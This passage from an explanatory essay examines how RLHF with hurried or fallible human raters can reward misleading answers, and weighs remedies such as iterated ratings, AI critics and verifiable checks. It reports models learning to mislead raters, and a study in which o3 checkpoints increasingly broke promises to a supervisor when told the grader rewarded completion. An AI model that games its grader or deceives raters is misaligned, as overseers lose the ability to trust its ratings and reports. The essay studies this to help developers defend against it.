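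The percentages are therefore a poor guide to what ordinary RLHF does. The experiment is better read as a test of what happens when the reward carries almost no information about the truth, which in Xing's terms is an attention multiplier near zero. Developers can avoid this in a reading task by supplying the passage, but it is harder to avoid when the raters themselves lack the time or knowledge to check an answer. Chandna and colleagues also accept that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and say this has already happened in products trained on users' feedback.

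### Models that learn what the grader wants

In the cases so far, a model could have picked up a misleading style because that style earned reward. A more worrying possibility is that a model learns to work out what its grader will reward and do that. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) looked for this in versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved during reinforcement learning, before any safety training, with an automated grader scoring the model's outputs.

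They made two copies of each version and trained them on invented documents. One set of documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that prefers honesty. The other set swapped the two. The researchers then gave each copy a coding task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to its supervisor:

| Version of o3 | Broke its promise when the grader rewards completion | Broke its promise when the grader rewards honesty |
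|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 points to 78. Across 14 coding evaluations, the models also moved towards the grader's preferred coding style during training. Their preference between two other parties, such as users and developers, changed much less when the documents set those parties against each other, so the models were not just becoming more obedient to everyone.

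A model of this kind can exploit a weakness in human raters before any rater has rewarded it for doing so. If it learns from a document that raters rarely check references, it could start to invent them. It would also look well behaved wherever the raters happen to reward what the developer wants, so good ratings would not distinguish it from a model that shares the developer's aims. However, the experiment does not show that models treat human raters as they treat an automated grader, and the trend appeared on only some tasks.

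### Whether raters' standards follow the system

A rater who has read polished answers for a month may mark down an answer they would have praised at the start. They may also come to see the system's usual length and tone as normal, and find anything else odd.

There are some reasons to expect this. In Ariely and colleagues' experiments, the first price people saw affected the prices they asked for long afterwards, and Ou and colleagues concluded that an optimiser's proposals had influenced what people chose next. Dandekar and colleagues showed that priming people about a system's abilities changes their preferences, and they suggest that raters may base their beliefs on how the system currently seems to behave. If so, those beliefs would change as the system improves.

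Direct evidence is thin, though, because none of these studies followed raters from one version of a language model to the next.

A developer could test whether exposure to the system has changed raters' choices by keeping some pairs of answers from the first round. Several rounds later, the regular raters would judge those pairs again, as would newcomers who have never seen the system's answers. If the regular raters now choose differently and the newcomers choose as the regular raters once did, exposure is the likely cause. The result matters most when raters score each answer separately. If they have become stricter, a reward model trained on scores from the early and later rounds will learn to mark down whatever is typical of the newer answers.

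### What fresh ratings can correct

Developers can address some of these worries by training in rounds. When a system exploits a flaw in its reward model, the resulting answers appear in the next batch, and raters can reject them.

*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) used a simulation to measure how well collecting fresh labels in each round works. A large reward model stood in for the human raters, and much smaller reward models learned from its choices. The large model's score for the trained language model counted as the true score. In the first round, the true score eventually fell below zero as the language model drifted further from its starting point. After four rounds of fresh labels, it stayed positive at the same distance. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a small gap between the learned reward and the true one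 remained.

Reward models trained on the labels from all rounds did better than those trained on only the latest. Restarting the language model from its original version each round was also safest, because a model that had already exploited a bad reward was hard to repair.

But the simulated raters in this experiment were right by definition, because their labels came from the same model that measured success. The only errors to correct were those of the smaller reward models, so the experiment can't show what happens when the raters are wrong too.

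If an unlucky first batch of ratings makes the reward model favour bullet points, the system writes far too many, new raters object, and the error disappears. New ratings don't correct a weakness that all raters share. In the earlier example, where 44% of raters choose the better answer, a majority of 101 raters is wrong about 90% of the time, and a majority of 1,001 almost always. The next round's raters approve the confident tone again, so their labels seem to confirm the earlier ones.

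Whether the error then grows depends on how the developer trains. The confident answer's fitted lead is 0.25, so with a β of 0.1 the ideal solution multiplies that answer's odds by about 12. If every round restarts from the original model and the lead stays the same, the factor remains about 12, so the raters' mistake persists but doesn't compound. If each round continues from the previous round's model and measures drift from there, four rounds multiply the odds by about 22,000.

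Fresh ratings can still correct a weakness that raters share if training exploits it so heavily that people notice. Raters who like a little flattery, for example, may well object to a paragraph of it. Fresh ratings do not limit errors that stay hidden however often they occur, such as invented statistics that nobody checks.

### What the remedies have achieved

The most direct remedy is to help raters notice more, and researchers have proposed doing this with AI critics that point out errors, debates between AI systems, automatically written tests and splitting a task into smaller parts. Wen and colleagues noted in 2024 that most studies of these aids had not tested them on subtle, misleading errors, so it was largely unknown how much they helped there.

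If a critic raised the attention multiplier from 0.5 to 1, Xing's lower bound for the pair with a true difference of 0.25 would fall from 208 labels to 52. The critic would then save money if a rating with its help cost less than four times as much as one without. But a critic that praises confident answers or misses the same mistakes as the raters would lead all of them to make the same error. A developer can check for this by planting known errors in some answers and comparing how often raters catch them with and without the critic.

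Expertise alone may not be enough. The evaluators in Wen and colleagues' programming task knew Python, could run the code and earned up to $9 for a correct verdict, but they still approved more wrong programs after the model's training. The study did not compare them with stronger or weaker programmers, so it does not show how much greater expertise would help. Time may matter as much as expertise. The dataset's correct answers for the reading task came from people with no time limit, while the evaluators had three minutes for passages of about 5,000 tokens (word pieces).

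Asking raters about each criterion separately stops a warm tone from directly making up for a factual error. MultiPref, the dataset that Kaufmann and colleagues used, records which answer is more helpful, more truthful and less harmful. Meta trained one reward model for safety and another for helpfulness. On the safety pairs, the safety model agreed with raters 64.5% of the time and the helpfulness model 62.8%. On the helpfulness pairs, the helpfulness model led by 63.2% to 56.2%. Each model specialised, but measuring how much splitting helped would require a comparison with a single model trained on the same data. Meta also dropped any pair in which the rater had chosen an unsafe answer over a safe one, which removed one kind of mistake that developers already know about.

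Training models on a check of correctness instead of raters' approval works well where such a check exists. When Wen and colleagues did this, the models' outputs were correct more often, and the wrong ones misled people far less often. A method for detecting misleading answers from a model's internal activity did little better than guessing on their models, although it had almost perfectly identified a model deliberately trained to write flawed code.

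In Wolf and colleagues' first round, stopping training before the true score collapsed would also have avoided most of the damage. But it is hard to know when to stop, because the learned reward keeps rising. Oh and colleagues found that models trained against a small, weak AI judge often won over 90% of that judge's comparisons, while their accuracy on general benchmarks sometimes fell by more than 10%. The decision to stop therefore has to be based on something the system is not training on, such as a sample of answers that experts check without a time limit. If the same hurried raters check the sample, they will have the same weaknesses as in training, and the system will seem to be improving.

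The developer can also stop asking questions before the raters run out of patience. Bıyık and colleagues prove that a system which selects questions by information gain should stop as soon as no available question is expected to provide enough information to justify asking it. In the earlier example, if the system has no idea which option is better, one answer gives about 0.16 bits when the difference is 1 and the rater pays full attention. With a difference of 0.25 and half the attention, an answer gives about 0.003 bits, and the rater's time is better spent on a different pair.
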